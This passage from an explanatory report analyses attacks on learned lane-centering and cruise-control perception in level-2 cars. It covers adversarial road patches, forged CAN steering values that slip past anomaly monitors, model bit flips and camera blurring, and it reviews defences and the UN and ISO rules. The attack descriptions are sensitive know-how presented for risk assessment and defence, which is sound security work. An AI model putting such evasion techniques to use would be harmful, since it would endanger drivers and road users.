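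| Expertise | Several experts: 8 | One expert: 6 | One expert: 6 |
| Knowledge | Public: 0 | Public: 0 | Confidential: 7 |
| Opportunity | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Specialized: 4 | Specialized: 4 | Specialized: 4 |
| Total | 30 | 15 | 22 |
| Feasibility | Very low | Medium | Low |
| Risk with severe impact | 2 | 4 | 3 |

The last row uses the standard's example matrix, which combines impact and feasibility into a risk from 1 to 5. The patch and its effect on the car are the same in every column, yet the risk doubles once someone has published a method that works. Breier and Hou found the same sensitivity in attacks on car hardware. One of their examples, disturbing a chip with an electromagnetic pulse, can receive any of the four feasibility ratings, depending on who attacks and what others have published. For openpilot, the middle column describes the version that Sato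 and colleagues attacked, not the current one.

The standard also permits a simpler method that rates feasibility only by where the attacker has to be. Feasibility is high for an attack over a network, medium from an adjacent position, low if the attack needs local access, and very low if it needs physical access. A road patch fits this scale badly because it is a physical object, but the attacker never touches the car. An assessor who classifies it as "physical" gets a risk of 2, while one who chooses "adjacent" gets 4.

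Impact ratings vary too. *SoK*, a survey of camera attacks by Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, shares its short title with the CAN survey mentioned earlier. It rates one attack on lane detection as major instead of severe, with a risk of 3. Its scores are not directly comparable with those above because it leaves out the time factor and measures opportunity by the attacker's distance from the car. An assessor might also argue that the driver of a level-2 car will often prevent the worst outcome, but the simulated results for false curvature make that a weak argument when the car drifts quickly.

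A network attack on hand-written lane keeping can receive a higher risk rating than the patch. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (ud din and Ahmed, 2026) gives such an attack 8 points, which means high feasibility. Combined with severe impact, that produces a risk of 5. But the paper assumes that the attacker can already read and replace messages on the bus. If the attacker first had to find a remote way in, and this took an expert up to six months, the total would rise to 27 points, which means lower feasibility, and the risk would fall to 2. An attacker who can plug a device into the car doesn't need to find a remote way in.

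These ratings can't establish which attack is more dangerous, because plausible assumptions about the attacker's starting point move both from 2 to at least 4. The method is more useful for showing which assumption matters for each attack. The patch's rating depends on whether the attacker can get the network or a good substitute, and the forged messages' rating depends on whether the attacker can get onto the bus.

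### Entry without network access

Attacks through the scene are the strongest reason to treat learned perception differently. *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving* (2021), a report by Dede, Naydenov and colleagues for the European Union's cybersecurity agency and its Joint Research Centre, points out that these attacks may not require any access to the car's internal systems. Separating the entertainment unit from the steering bus, for example, does not stop an attacker from misleading the perception system with paint on the road.

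One objection is that someone who can reach the road has easier ways to cause a crash, such as leaving a concrete block in the lane or pouring oil on a bend. Breier and Hou formalize this idea for hardware attacks, where a sophisticated path adds nothing to the assessment if a simpler one reaches the same goal and is no harder on any factor. By that reasoning, the patch matters little if the attacker only wants a crash at a certain place.

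A patch on the road matters more if the attacker wants something a concrete block can't provide. If it looks like a road repair, it may go unnoticed after the crash, and it may affect only cars that run a certain network. These advantages would matter to someone who wanted to target one owner or damage one carmaker's reputation. But the patch is less reliable than a block, and the attacker has to know which software the car runs.

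The roadside attacker also has limited reach, because someone has to place a patch at each location. The entertainment-unit attacker could be on the other side of the country, as Miller and Valasek's work on the Jeep showed. Learned perception therefore gives an attacker a new way in, but one that is much harder to use on thousands of cars at once.

### Control that lasts for the whole drive

Lane centering can control the steering for hours, whereas a parking assistant steers for perhaps a minute at walking pace and should reject requests at any other time. On a 40-minute motorway drive at 30 m/s, a lane-centering system steers for 72 kilometres, and the steering controller expects new commands throughout. An attacker who corrupts the source of those commands therefore doesn't first have to get the controller into a mode that accepts them.

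A lane-centering system would need the same authority over steering, for just as long, if it were hand-written code instead of a neural network. Keen Lab's gamepad demonstration supports this, because the researchers replaced the steering angle after the vision software had finished. That authority is the main reason the risk from the entertainment unit grows in the three-car comparison.

Carmakers can argue that a fair comparison should also count the crashes that assistance prevents, which is right in principle as long as the benefit comes from the same function as the risk. Automatic emergency braking acts for a few seconds and needs no steering interface, so the first two cars could have it as well. The crashes it prevents therefore don't justify letting a network steer for 72 kilometres. Lane centering would need its own evidence, based on what drivers do when they have it and how attentive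 they remain.

### Code that is hard to verify and tasks that are hard to specify

Dede and colleagues write that learned components follow implicit rules derived from statistical analysis of large amounts of data. An engineer can't read those rules the way they can read a program, but a program written by hand isn't necessarily easy to verify either.

The dispute over Toyota's electronic throttle is the best-known example. After many reports of unintended acceleration, NASA engineers examined the system for NHTSA. In 2011 they reported finding no electronic fault that explained dangerous acceleration at high speed, though they had not proved that one was impossible. In 2013, software experts testifying in an Oklahoma court about the 2007 Camry crash described the memory and watchdog weaknesses mentioned in the account of E-Gas. The jury held Toyota liable.

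The findings could both be true. NASA had looked for a fault that explained the reports, while the experts in court argued that the code contained defects that could have caused one crash. But skilled people spent a long time studying a program with a fairly simple job, and they still did not give the public an agreed answer about what it had done.

Even so, everyone in the dispute knew that the engine should produce very little torque when the driver isn't pressing the pedal and cruise control is off. Poor code makes a failure more likely, but the rule still holds, and an E-Gas monitor can enforce it.

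In lane centering, by contrast, engineers can test whether the computer correctly performs the multiplications and additions that make up most of the code that runs the neural network. Even a perfect result would show only that the network's output follows from its parameters and the image, not that the lane is where the network places it. An attacker can therefore cause a wrong command even when all the code works as intended.

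The comparison supports this reason better than the one about control authority, but the reason isn't specific to neural networks. A hand-written lane detector also has no exact formula for a lane in every kind of light and weather. Its programmers would at least know which features it uses, such as a line's contrast and width, and could check each one separately.

### Errors that look like normal driving

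A small steering error can resemble an ordinary correction, which makes it hard for monitoring software to notice. ud din and Ahmed show that this can happen without learned perception. They simulated a lane-keeping controller based on standard control equations, which received the car's sideways position as a number over the CAN bus. The attacker replaced that number with false values close to those normal driving would produce.

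The car moved up to 1.25 metres from its intended path, past the 0.9-metre limit. It spent 9.21 of the attack's 9.6 seconds outside its lane, while its reported position stayed inside. The researchers ran seven monitors, five of which used neural networks, and set each to raise a false alarm on about 1% of normal measurements. During the attack, none flagged more than 2.4% of measurements. When the attacker sent random values instead, the best monitor flagged 99.9%.

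The simulated vehicle weighed 380 kilograms and travelled at 20 km/h, so a driver would have had plenty of time to take over. The monitors may also have been closer to detecting the attack than the percentages suggest. At 1,000 measurements per second, an alarm rate of 2.4% over 9.6 seconds produces about 230 alarms, compared with 96 at the normal rate. Software that counted alarms over several seconds might detect the difference, although a new manoeuvre could also raise the count.

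The experiment exposes a gap in the risk method as well. ISO/SAE 21434 gave this attack a risk of 5, and it gave the same 5 to random values, which the monitors caught almost at once. Detection plays no part in the score. ud din and Ahmed therefore propose an additional factor:

risk = 1 + impact × feasibility × share of the attack that the best monitor misses

For an attack with severe impact and high feasibility, impact times feasibility is 4 on the standard's numerical scale. The risk is 1 plus that product multiplied by the monitor's miss rate. If the best monitor misses 98% of the attack, the risk falls only from 5 to about 4.9. If it misses 21%, as it did when the attacker replayed old measurements, the risk falls to about 1.8. The formula assumes that detection prevents harm, which is true only if the car or driver can respond safely in time. A lane-centering system that switches off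 in a bend may not leave enough time.

Attacks on both paths are therefore stealthy, but they are hidden in different places. The attacker in ud din and Ahmed's work creates a false number that doesn't match the car's true position, so a second position sensor could expose it. With a road patch, the message contains exactly what the network calculated, so a monitor that checks only bus traffic has no forged message to find. A second camera would also record the same patch.

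### One flaw in many cars

Cars that run the same driving model share its mistakes, but cars had software and hardware in common long before they had neural networks in common. gHale (2026), in *Cloudy View of Auto's Weak Spot*, notes that several carmakers often use chips from the same manufacturer, so a method that works on one car may work on another brand. Because a driving model usually belongs to one carmaker, a flaw in a widely used chip or code library could affect more cars than a flaw in any one model.

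The shared model changes how an attacker can use a common weakness. An attacker who finds a bug in an entertainment unit still needs a connection to each car, but one who finds a pattern that misleads a model could place it on a busy road and affect every passing car that runs that model and has assistance on. The attacker doesn't need to know who owns the cars. However, a pattern that works from only one position may fail for most of them.

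The risk method handles scale poorly in both cases. The impact criteria that Kühr and colleagues reproduce cover how badly people are injured and which vehicle functions fail, but not how many cars are affected. A fatal attack on one car and an update that could cause the same crash in a million cars would both count as severe.

### What testers find in practice

Most of the flaws that security researchers find in cars have little to do with perception. *Towards Understanding and Characterizing Vulnerabilities in Intelligent Connected Vehicles through Real-World Exploits* (Wang, Ning and colleagues, 2026) covers 649 flaws reproducible on real cars. Of these, 592 came from eight contests in China in 2023 and 2024, in which teams attacked 48 cars from 19 manufacturers. Researchers submitted the other 57 separately. The "exploits" in the title are therefore authorized tests.

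The manufacturers' cloud platforms had 37.8% of the flaws and entertainment units had another 32.0%. The most common type of flaw was poor access control, and 75 flaws were weak passwords. Driver-assistance computers, gateways and other control units together had 46 flaws, or about 7%.

Level-2 cars had 11.6 flaws each on average, compared with 4.3 for level-1 cars. That looks like evidence against level 2 until the flaws are split by location. These averages follow from the published counts:

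| Location of the flaws | Level 1 (6 cars) | Level 2 (36 cars) | Level 3 (6 cars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment unit | 1.7 | 5.1 | 1.3 |
| Cloud platform | 1.0 | 2.6 | 0.7 |
| Phone app | 0 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Driver-assistance computer, gateway and other control units | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| All locations, including those not listed | 4.3 | 11.6 | 5.3 |

The level-2 cars' extra flaws were mainly in their entertainment units and online services. They had slightly fewer flaws per car than the level-1 cars in the component group that includes driver-assistance computers. That difference means little with only six level-1 cars, but the table doesn't support the idea that learned perception caused the higher total. A more likely explanation is that level-2 cars tend to be newer and better connected.

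Wang, Ning and colleagues classify 38% of the flaws as ones that could lead to "control hijacking", which they define as control over critical functions such as steering or braking. They label only ten flaws, or 1.5%, "driving accident". The first label probably also covers less serious kinds of control, because if 38% of the flaws gave an attacker the steering or brakes, far more than ten should be able to cause an accident. Five of the ten let an attacker install software on a control unit. The other five involve false GPS signals, which can also enter a car without network access.

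Researchers in Gothenburg reached a similar result from public records. They studied 413 flaws in automotive software, about 45% of which were rated high severity (Nordqvist, 2026, *Connected-car security risks increasingly sit in apps and cloud services*). External applications made up the largest share, at 36.2%, followed by chips and embedded software at 23.5% (Öz, 2026, *Your Car's Biggest Security Weakness Could Be Somewhere Unexpected*). Only 17 flaws relevant to cars appeared in the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used, and some of these may have been used only against other products that contain the same chips and libraries.

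Both studies support the advice of Basu, one of the Gothenburg researchers, that carmakers strictly separate driving systems from entertainment and online services. An attacker with ordinary skills is more likely to find a weak password than to calculate a road pattern, and if the networks are badly separated, that password may give the attacker access to the steering.

Neither study can show that perception attacks are rare. Wang, Ning and colleagues counted only software flaws and excluded types related to autonomous-vehicle components, which partly explains why their data contain no sensor flaws. The Gothenburg study used databases of reported software flaws, which would not normally list a misleading pattern on a road.

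In 2021, Dede and colleagues wrote that the evidence on attacks against AI in cars was limited to theory and experiments in controlled environments. Five years later, the two studies of software flaws can't show whether that has changed. Confirming a malicious attack would require evidence that someone placed a pattern deliberately and that the car's network responded to it. Investigators would need the camera images and the network's output from the seconds before the crash, and preferably the pattern itself, recovered before someone removed it or rain washed it away.

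## Designs and rules that narrow the attack surface

A road pattern, a forged steering message and an altered model affect a car at different points, so a defence against one may not stop the others. Carmakers can add protection at the sensors, in the planning code, alongside the neural network, and in the car's computers and wiring. UN regulations require some protection, but they mostly leave carmakers to work out which attacks matter and how to test for them.

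### Cross-checks between sensors

A car that compares its camera's readings with those from radar and lidar can detect a painted pattern that makes the camera misjudge the gap to the vehicle ahead. Radar measures that vehicle's distance and speed directly, and the paint does not change the radar echo. Lidar, which scans the surroundings with laser pulses, also measures the vehicle's shape.

The benefit depends on how the software combines the readings. In the earlier cruise-control example, the desired gap was 41.5 metres and the network estimated the actual gap at 45. Suppose a radar correctly measures the gap as 30 metres. If the software averages the two readings, it gets 37.5 metres, and the car slows at 0.2 m/s² instead of the correct 0.58. If it uses the shorter reading, the car slows at the correct rate.

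If the software always uses the shorter of two sensors' distance readings, a single false radar echo can make the car brake. The software could instead brake only when both sensors report an obstacle, but then an attacker could prevent braking by blinding either one. A third sensor would add cost but allow a majority vote, so an attacker would have to deceive two sensors at once.

Sensor fusion means combining data from several sensors. The 2026 *SoK* by Khan, Islam and Hasan covers 48 studies of attacks on perception. Researchers who had defeated a single sensor often recommended fusion without testing whether it would stop their attack. Only seven of the studies attacked fused systems, and some of those manipulated just one sensor.

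Khan and colleagues also simulated an attack on two sensors by inserting a picture of a pedestrian into a camera image and a matching cluster of points into the lidar data. The software reported a pedestrian with a confidence score of 0.74, compared with 0.43 for a real car in the same scene.

This is weak evidence against fusion. The researchers inserted the data by computer, and they note that a real attacker would have to get infrared light past the camera's filter and time false laser pulses precisely. They show one representative scene and give no success rate. They also classify PointPillars, the detection network they used, as lidar-only, so the false camera image may have contributed little.

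Driving networks with built-in sensor fusion can still fail when only their cameras are attacked. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) disturbed the cameras of two such networks, Transfuser and Interfuser, on a simulated 1.1-kilometre route. One attack blurred the images, as sound waves can do by interfering with a camera's stabiliser. When it blurred every image, Transfuser's driving score fell from 100 to 0.13.

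The score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each violation, such as 0.6 for a collision with another vehicle. Blurring one image in eleven, about two a second, still reduced Transfuser's score to 36, the result of two such collisions. The other sensors worked normally throughout, so fusion inside a learned network does not guarantee that a good reading will outweigh a bad one.

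Cross-checks help least with steering, because radar does not detect painted lines. Lidar can often detect them because they reflect more brightly than the road, but many level-2 cars have no lidar.

### Detecting a manipulated image

Sahu and colleagues also built a small neural network, AD², to detect attacks on the cameras. It compares images from three cameras with overlapping views, then compares them with the images from a twentieth of a second earlier. A distortion tends to disturb the match between cameras or between successive images.

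The detector correctly classified all 4,450 test samples, which included clean images and images showing three kinds of attack: blur, coloured stripes from electromagnetic interference, and ghost objects added to the digital image. It has 1.1 million parameters and takes 0.16 milliseconds per sample on a workstation graphics card, so it adds little computing time.

Even with no false alarms in this test's 1,780 clean samples, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 0.17%, at 95% confidence. On the road, at 20 images a second, that rate would mean around 120 false alarms an hour.

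Sahu and colleagues had also trained the detector on the same three kinds of attack. They tried another method that learns only what clean images look like and so could, in principle, catch unfamiliar attacks. It detected the blur but labelled almost every clean image as an attack. They also assumed that the attacker did not know about the detector.

A patch on the road is probably harder to detect by checking whether the camera images match. It is a real object, so it appears in the right place in every camera and moves naturally from one image to the next.

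Sahu and colleagues suggest that after an alarm, the car could switch to a backup controller that brings it to a safe stop, but they leave this to future work. In a level-2 car, the alarm could also alert the driver, who then needs time to respond.

### Planning for uncertainty

Planning software can become more cautious whenever the network's output is uncertain, without having to determine whether an attack is the cause. In *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* (2021), Jiao, Liang and colleagues tested this idea on an older version of openpilot with Dirty Road patches.

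That version steered by averaging the detected lane lines and a path predicted by the network, weighting each by the network's confidence in it. Near a patch, confidence in the lane lines dropped sharply, so the planner relied more on the predicted path, which the patch had also bent.

Jiao and colleagues estimate two kinds of uncertainty. Data uncertainty comes from noise in the image, and the network learns to estimate it during training. Model uncertainty comes from a lack of similar training examples. To estimate it, the software runs the network 20 times on the same image, randomly disabling about a fifth of the units in certain layers each time. If the 20 answers differ widely, the model uncertainty is high. The two combine as

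σ²(total) = σ²(data) + σ²(model)

where σ is the standard deviation, a measure of the typical error. If the data uncertainty is 0.4 metres and the model uncertainty 0.3, the total is √(0.16 + 0.09), or 0.5 metres. The planner moves each lane line inwards by that amount and plans a cautious path between them.

The weight of the cautious path depends on the network's confidence. If confidence is 0.3 for the left line and 0.2 for the right, the overall confidence is 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.44. If that is below a set threshold, the cautious path gets a weight of 56% and openpilot's original path gets 44%. The car also brakes, and the planner can reuse the most confident result from the last seven images.

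The researchers tested 12 patch settings in a closed-loop simulator at 72 km/h. With the original software, the car drifted 0.8 to 1.2 metres sideways, enough to leave its lane. The new version reduced the drift to 0.1 to 0.4 metres, which kept the car in its lane. The reduction ranged from 55% to 91%, depending on where the patch lay and how many of its pixels the attacker could change.

These are large improvements, but only against a patch that makes the network less confident. An attacker who knew about the defence could design the pattern to keep confidence high as well as bend the path. Jiao and colleagues did not test such a patch. The stored images also cover only 0.35 seconds, while a long patch can stay in view for several seconds.

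If the car brakes when the network's confidence is low, an attacker could slow it with a pattern that merely confuses the network. Worn markings or glare might also slow it. The method also requires more computation because it runs the network 20 times per image. That was feasible with the small network of the time, but openpilot's current model has 382 million parameters. Openpilot also no longer steers by lane lines, so the method would have to estimate the uncertainty of the planned path instead.

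The other network Sahu and colleagues tested, Interfuser, has a safety controller that applies fixed constraints to its driving. They credit this controller with Interfuser's smaller losses under attack. But without an attack, Interfuser completed only 74% of the route, because it drove slowly and stopped unnecessarily until time ran out. In three of the attacked runs, it finished with a perfect score. The results come from a single route and vary too much to show how much the controller helped.

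### Persistence and rate checks on braking

Some errors last only a few images, so software can wait for confirmation before it brakes hard. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025) simulated such errors in lidar-based adaptive cruise control and emergency braking. They wrote typical errors directly into the list of detected objects instead of reproducing the attacks that might cause them.

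On the highway, a phantom obstacle triggered emergency braking in 41.8% of runs, and most of these phantoms lasted less than 0.3 seconds. Missing obstacles were more dangerous. When the vehicle ahead vanished from the data for more than 0.4 seconds, 27.3% of highway runs ended in a collision. The controller treated the vehicle as new when it reappeared, which delayed braking by 0.6 seconds on average.

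The researchers then added three safeguards:

| Safeguard | Error it addresses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking only after three detections in a row | Phantom obstacle | 63.7% fewer false emergency stops |
| Limit on how fast the braking command may change | Detections that flicker on and off | No more alternating braking and acceleration in 78.5% of affected runs |
| Lower speed when detections become unstable | Missing vehicle | Highway collisions fell from 27.3% to 9.4% |

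The lower speed increased travel time by 6.8%. Waiting for three detections also delays the response to a real obstacle. At 20 detections a second, the two extra detections take a tenth of a second, during which a car at 30 m/s travels 3 metres. A vehicle that has just reappeared after an attack would have to pass the same test again, when there is least time to react.

An attacker can respond to these safeguards by making the error last longer. None of them identifies a false object that stays in view, and Ganiuly and colleagues acknowledge that long gaps in detection remain a problem.

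The exact percentages may be unreliable. In runs without injected errors, the time to collision never fell below 1.6 seconds, yet emergency braking with a 1.2-second threshold activated in 6.1% of them. The study does not explain this discrepancy. It also tested only braking and speed, not steering. Openpilot already limits how fast steering commands can change, but a gentle curvature error passes that check.

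### A checker with its own sensor

A small, separate computer can check the neural network's commands and block dangerous ones. Engineers sometimes call this a doer/checker design. Like the E-Gas monitor, the checker can use simple code. But it needs its own sensor, or the same false scene will mislead both the checker and the network.

Consider a checker with a radar. For a slower vehicle ahead, it calculates the constant deceleration needed to avoid a collision:

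a = (closing speed)² / (2 × gap)

Suppose the checker starts braking when the deceleration needed to avoid a collision exceeds 2 m/s², whatever the network commands. In the camera-malware example, the car closed on another vehicle at 11.2 m/s, so the checker would start braking at a gap of 11.2² / (2 × 2), or about 31 metres. Openpilot's maximum braking of 3.5 m/s² can still avoid a collision down to a gap of 18 metres, so the checker would act more than a second before that point. The malware can alter every camera image without affecting the radar reading.

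The checker must receive the radar data directly, before other software merges it with the camera's estimate. The same is true of the independent emergency braking that Chen and colleagues simulated.

Suppose a road patch causes the same curvature error as before, 0.001 per metre, while the car is travelling at 30 m/s on an empty, straight road. The radar detects no obstacle, so the checker approves the command, and the car reaches the lane line after about 1.4 seconds.

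To stop this attack, the checker needs information about the road. A map and a gyroscope, which measures how fast the car turns, could provide it. With this error, the car turns 0.03 radians per second away from a road that the map shows as straight. If the checker allows a one-degree difference between the car's heading and the road's direction, it intervenes after 0.58 seconds, when the car has drifted only 15 centimetres.

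A smarter attacker could stay below the threshold by turning the car 0.9 degrees and then holding that direction. The car would reach the lane line after about 2.1 seconds. This is a useful 0.7 seconds longer than before, but still shorter than the 2.5-second reaction time in several of the studies. A tighter threshold would slow the drift further but would also block some ordinary corrections. Roadworks can also make the map wrong.

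The checker also needs a safe alternative to any command it rejects. Switching off the steering in a bend is unsafe, so a steering checker needs a backup path from another camera, a lidar or a map. Each added source makes the checker more complex.

### Signed software and protected memory

Signatures on update files protect a car only when it installs an update. A computer can also verify its software each time it starts, which is called secure boot. Secure boot might not have stopped Keen Lab's steering attack, because the researchers changed the program while it was running. Protection against such changes has to continue after start-up, for instance through read-only program memory.

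The network's parameters need the same protection. One method is to regularly calculate a hash of them, a short number that changes if any of the data changes, and compare it with a reference value in separate, protected memory. A model with 382 million parameters takes up 764 megabytes at 16 bits per parameter. A program that reads one gigabyte per second needs about three quarters of a second to check them all.

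That may be too slow. In the bit-flip simulations by Zhao and colleagues, faults chosen to steer the car to the right took it out of its lane after 1.3 seconds on average. Faster checks would detect the damage sooner but compete with the neural network for memory access. Once a check fails, the computer must stop using the model and reload a clean copy, and the driver may have to steer in the meantime.

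Limits on individual parameters require fewer resources. If all the parameters in one part of a network lie between −0.3 and 0.3, the software can reject a bit flip that changes 0.05 to 0.8, but it would miss one that changes 0.05 to −0.05, which is still within the range. Zhao and colleagues found damaging flips of both kinds, so limits would stop only some of them.

### Why authentication can't verify a steering angle

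In a car with well-separated networks, a gateway between the entertainment unit and the steering network passes only messages on an approved list. Such a gateway might have stopped the Jeep attackers from sending arbitrary commands through the entertainment unit. But it cannot block the driver-assistance computer's steering commands without disabling lane centering.

Message authentication, described earlier, protects against an impostor on the same network who lacks the secret key. For a steering command, the sender calculates the code from three inputs:

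code = f(key, counter, steering angle)

The counter prevents the attacker from replaying an old message. A random guess at a 24-bit code has about a one in 17 million chance of success.

This protection, with a 24-bit code and an 8-bit counter, takes up four of the eight data bytes in a classic CAN message. Carmakers must also install and manage keys in many small computers, and those computers must check the codes fast enough for the car to steer.

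An altered program on the driver-assistance computer can change the steering angle in a message from zero to two degrees before the computer adds the authentication code. The steering controller still accepts the message, because the code proves only that the sender held the key and that nobody changed the message on the way.

Storing the key in a separate security chip stops the attacker from copying it, but the altered program can still send the false angle to the chip and get a valid code back. A road patch or a damaged model can also lead to a false angle with a valid code, without any change to the program. In all these cases, protection depends on the command limits, an independent checker or the driver.

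Authentication also doesn't stop an attacker from forcing the lane-centering computer off the network, which can interrupt steering assistance without any forged messages. CAN XL has this flaw, and Georgia Tech reports that the researchers also recommend detecting unusual activity and have proposed changes to the standard.

### UN rules on cybersecurity and updates

UN Regulation 155 requires carmakers to operate a cybersecurity management system. For each type of vehicle, they must assess the risks, reduce them and test whether the protection works. The regulation has applied to all new cars in the European Union since July 2024. Its annex lists threats such as forged messages, manipulated software and interference with sensors, but it does not prescribe a test that exposes a neural network to an adversarial patch.

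Whether this regulation covers a pattern painted on the road is debatable. The regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components, and a painted pattern leaves every component intact. A carmaker could classify the problem as an ordinary weakness in perception. An approval authority could answer that the pattern interferes with a sensor in the way the annex describes. The authority's reading seems to fit the regulation's purpose better, since the attacker deliberately gives the car false input.

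UN Regulation 156, on software updates, requires carmakers to protect updates from manipulation, keep track of the software in each approved type of vehicle, and assess whether an update affects an approved function. A retrained driving model is a software change, so it has to go through this process. But the regulation does not require carmakers to search the model's parameters for backdoors.

*Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800), a voluntary specification published in 2024, gives carmakers guidance on unsafe behaviour caused by inadequate AI output, design errors or random hardware faults. A network that misreads a road patch produces inadequate output, but the specification focuses on safety, and carmakers handle deliberate attacks mainly through ISO/SAE 21434. Neither document specifies which patches to test.

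### What Regulation 171 requires of level-2 systems

The most specific rules are in UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which took effect in September 2024. According to GlobalAutoRegs, 61 parties to the UN agreement apply it. The regulation requires carmakers to protect a level-2 system's hardware and software from unauthorised changes and to comply with Regulation 156.

UNECE's requirements for a second line of defence are partial. The car must have automatic emergency braking, and the level-2 system may not switch it off or suppress it while assistance is active. This rules out disabling emergency braking during assisted driving, which Chen and colleagues describe in some cars. But a separate braking function can still use the same sensors and perception as cruise control. UNECE lists a separate backup system as only one possible response to failures, alongside reduced operation and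 switching the function off.

The carmaker must also have analysed cyber-attacks that affect safety. The approval authority checks this analysis, along with situations where a system without any fault misunderstands its surroundings. A road patch can create such a situation. The authority may run its own tests and could include a patch, but this part of the UNECE regulation does not require it to.

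In the compulsory fault test, the authority must simulate a failure in at least one unit but is not allowed to test several failures at once. The test therefore does not cover an attack that corrupts the camera and the radar together.

Carmakers must also declare how well their systems handle a list of traffic situations, including stationary vehicles, vehicles cutting in, pedestrians and cyclists. To claim a capability, a carmaker needs evidence that the system succeeds in at least 90% of the corresponding tests. None of the listed situations involves a pattern designed to mislead the system's perception.

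The authority then runs each basic test at least twice. If one run fails, it allows a third, and the car passes with two successes. A system that succeeded only half the time would pass half of these tests by luck, so the carmaker's own evidence matters. A few runs with ordinary vehicles also reveal little about rare patterns that an attacker has searched for.

A more general UNECE clause may offer stronger protection. It requires all of the system's control actions to remain controllable for the driver, taking reaction time into account. On a plain reading, this includes a wrong steering command caused by an attacker, but the clause does not set a reaction time. If an authority used 2.5 seconds, it would be hard to argue that a drift reaching the lane line in 1.4 seconds is controllable, but the same drift could be acceptable if the authority used a much shorter time.

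After approval, carmakers must report collisions that deploy an airbag or injure someone badly enough to need medical help, if assistance was on at the time or in the five seconds before. They must also investigate whether the system contributed. A patch that briefly pushes a car out of its lane without a crash does not trigger this report. The annual statistics include failures and other reasons the system switched off, but have no separate category for suspected attacks.

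### More freedom for the car in 2026

In June 2026, a UN committee adopted a second series of amendments to Regulation 171, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). The amendments allow the car to start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) says drivers may take their hands off the wheel during these manoeuvres on motorways but must keep them on elsewhere.

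ETSC, a European road-safety organisation, objects that a camera can check where drivers are looking but not whether they are paying attention. Attention also matters during attacks, because a quick reaction made a large difference to false-curvature accidents in simulations by Chen and colleagues.

Some governments also had doubts. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026) records that Norway thought the changes might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving, although it welcomed the improved driver monitoring. China asked for evidence that the earlier versions had been safe enough. The chair of the task force replied that each new series added uses for the technology rather than correcting safety deficiencies. The working group sent further amendments to a vote in November 2026.

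### China and the United States

China has separate mandatory standards for vehicle cybersecurity and software updates, GB 44495 and GB 44496, which have applied to new types of vehicle since January 2026. China's industry ministry published a draft mandatory standard for level-2 systems in September 2025, with a planned start in 2027. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China was still developing its national counterpart to Regulation 171 in January 2026 and was following the UN amendments closely.

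The United States does not apply these UN regulations. Carmakers certify their own cars as meeting federal safety standards, and no government authority approves a new model before sale. NHTSA's cybersecurity guidance, updated in 2022, is voluntary. A carmaker can therefore sell a level-2 car without fitting an independent sensor or showing the regulator how the car's perception responds to an attack.

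NHTSA has more power once cars are on the road. It can investigate defects and order recalls, and carmakers must report certain crashes involving driver assistance. According to ETSC, the European Union has no central agency doing this for assisted driving. NHTSA is therefore better placed to notice a pattern of similar crashes. A European approval authority has a better chance to demand an attack test before the first car is sold.
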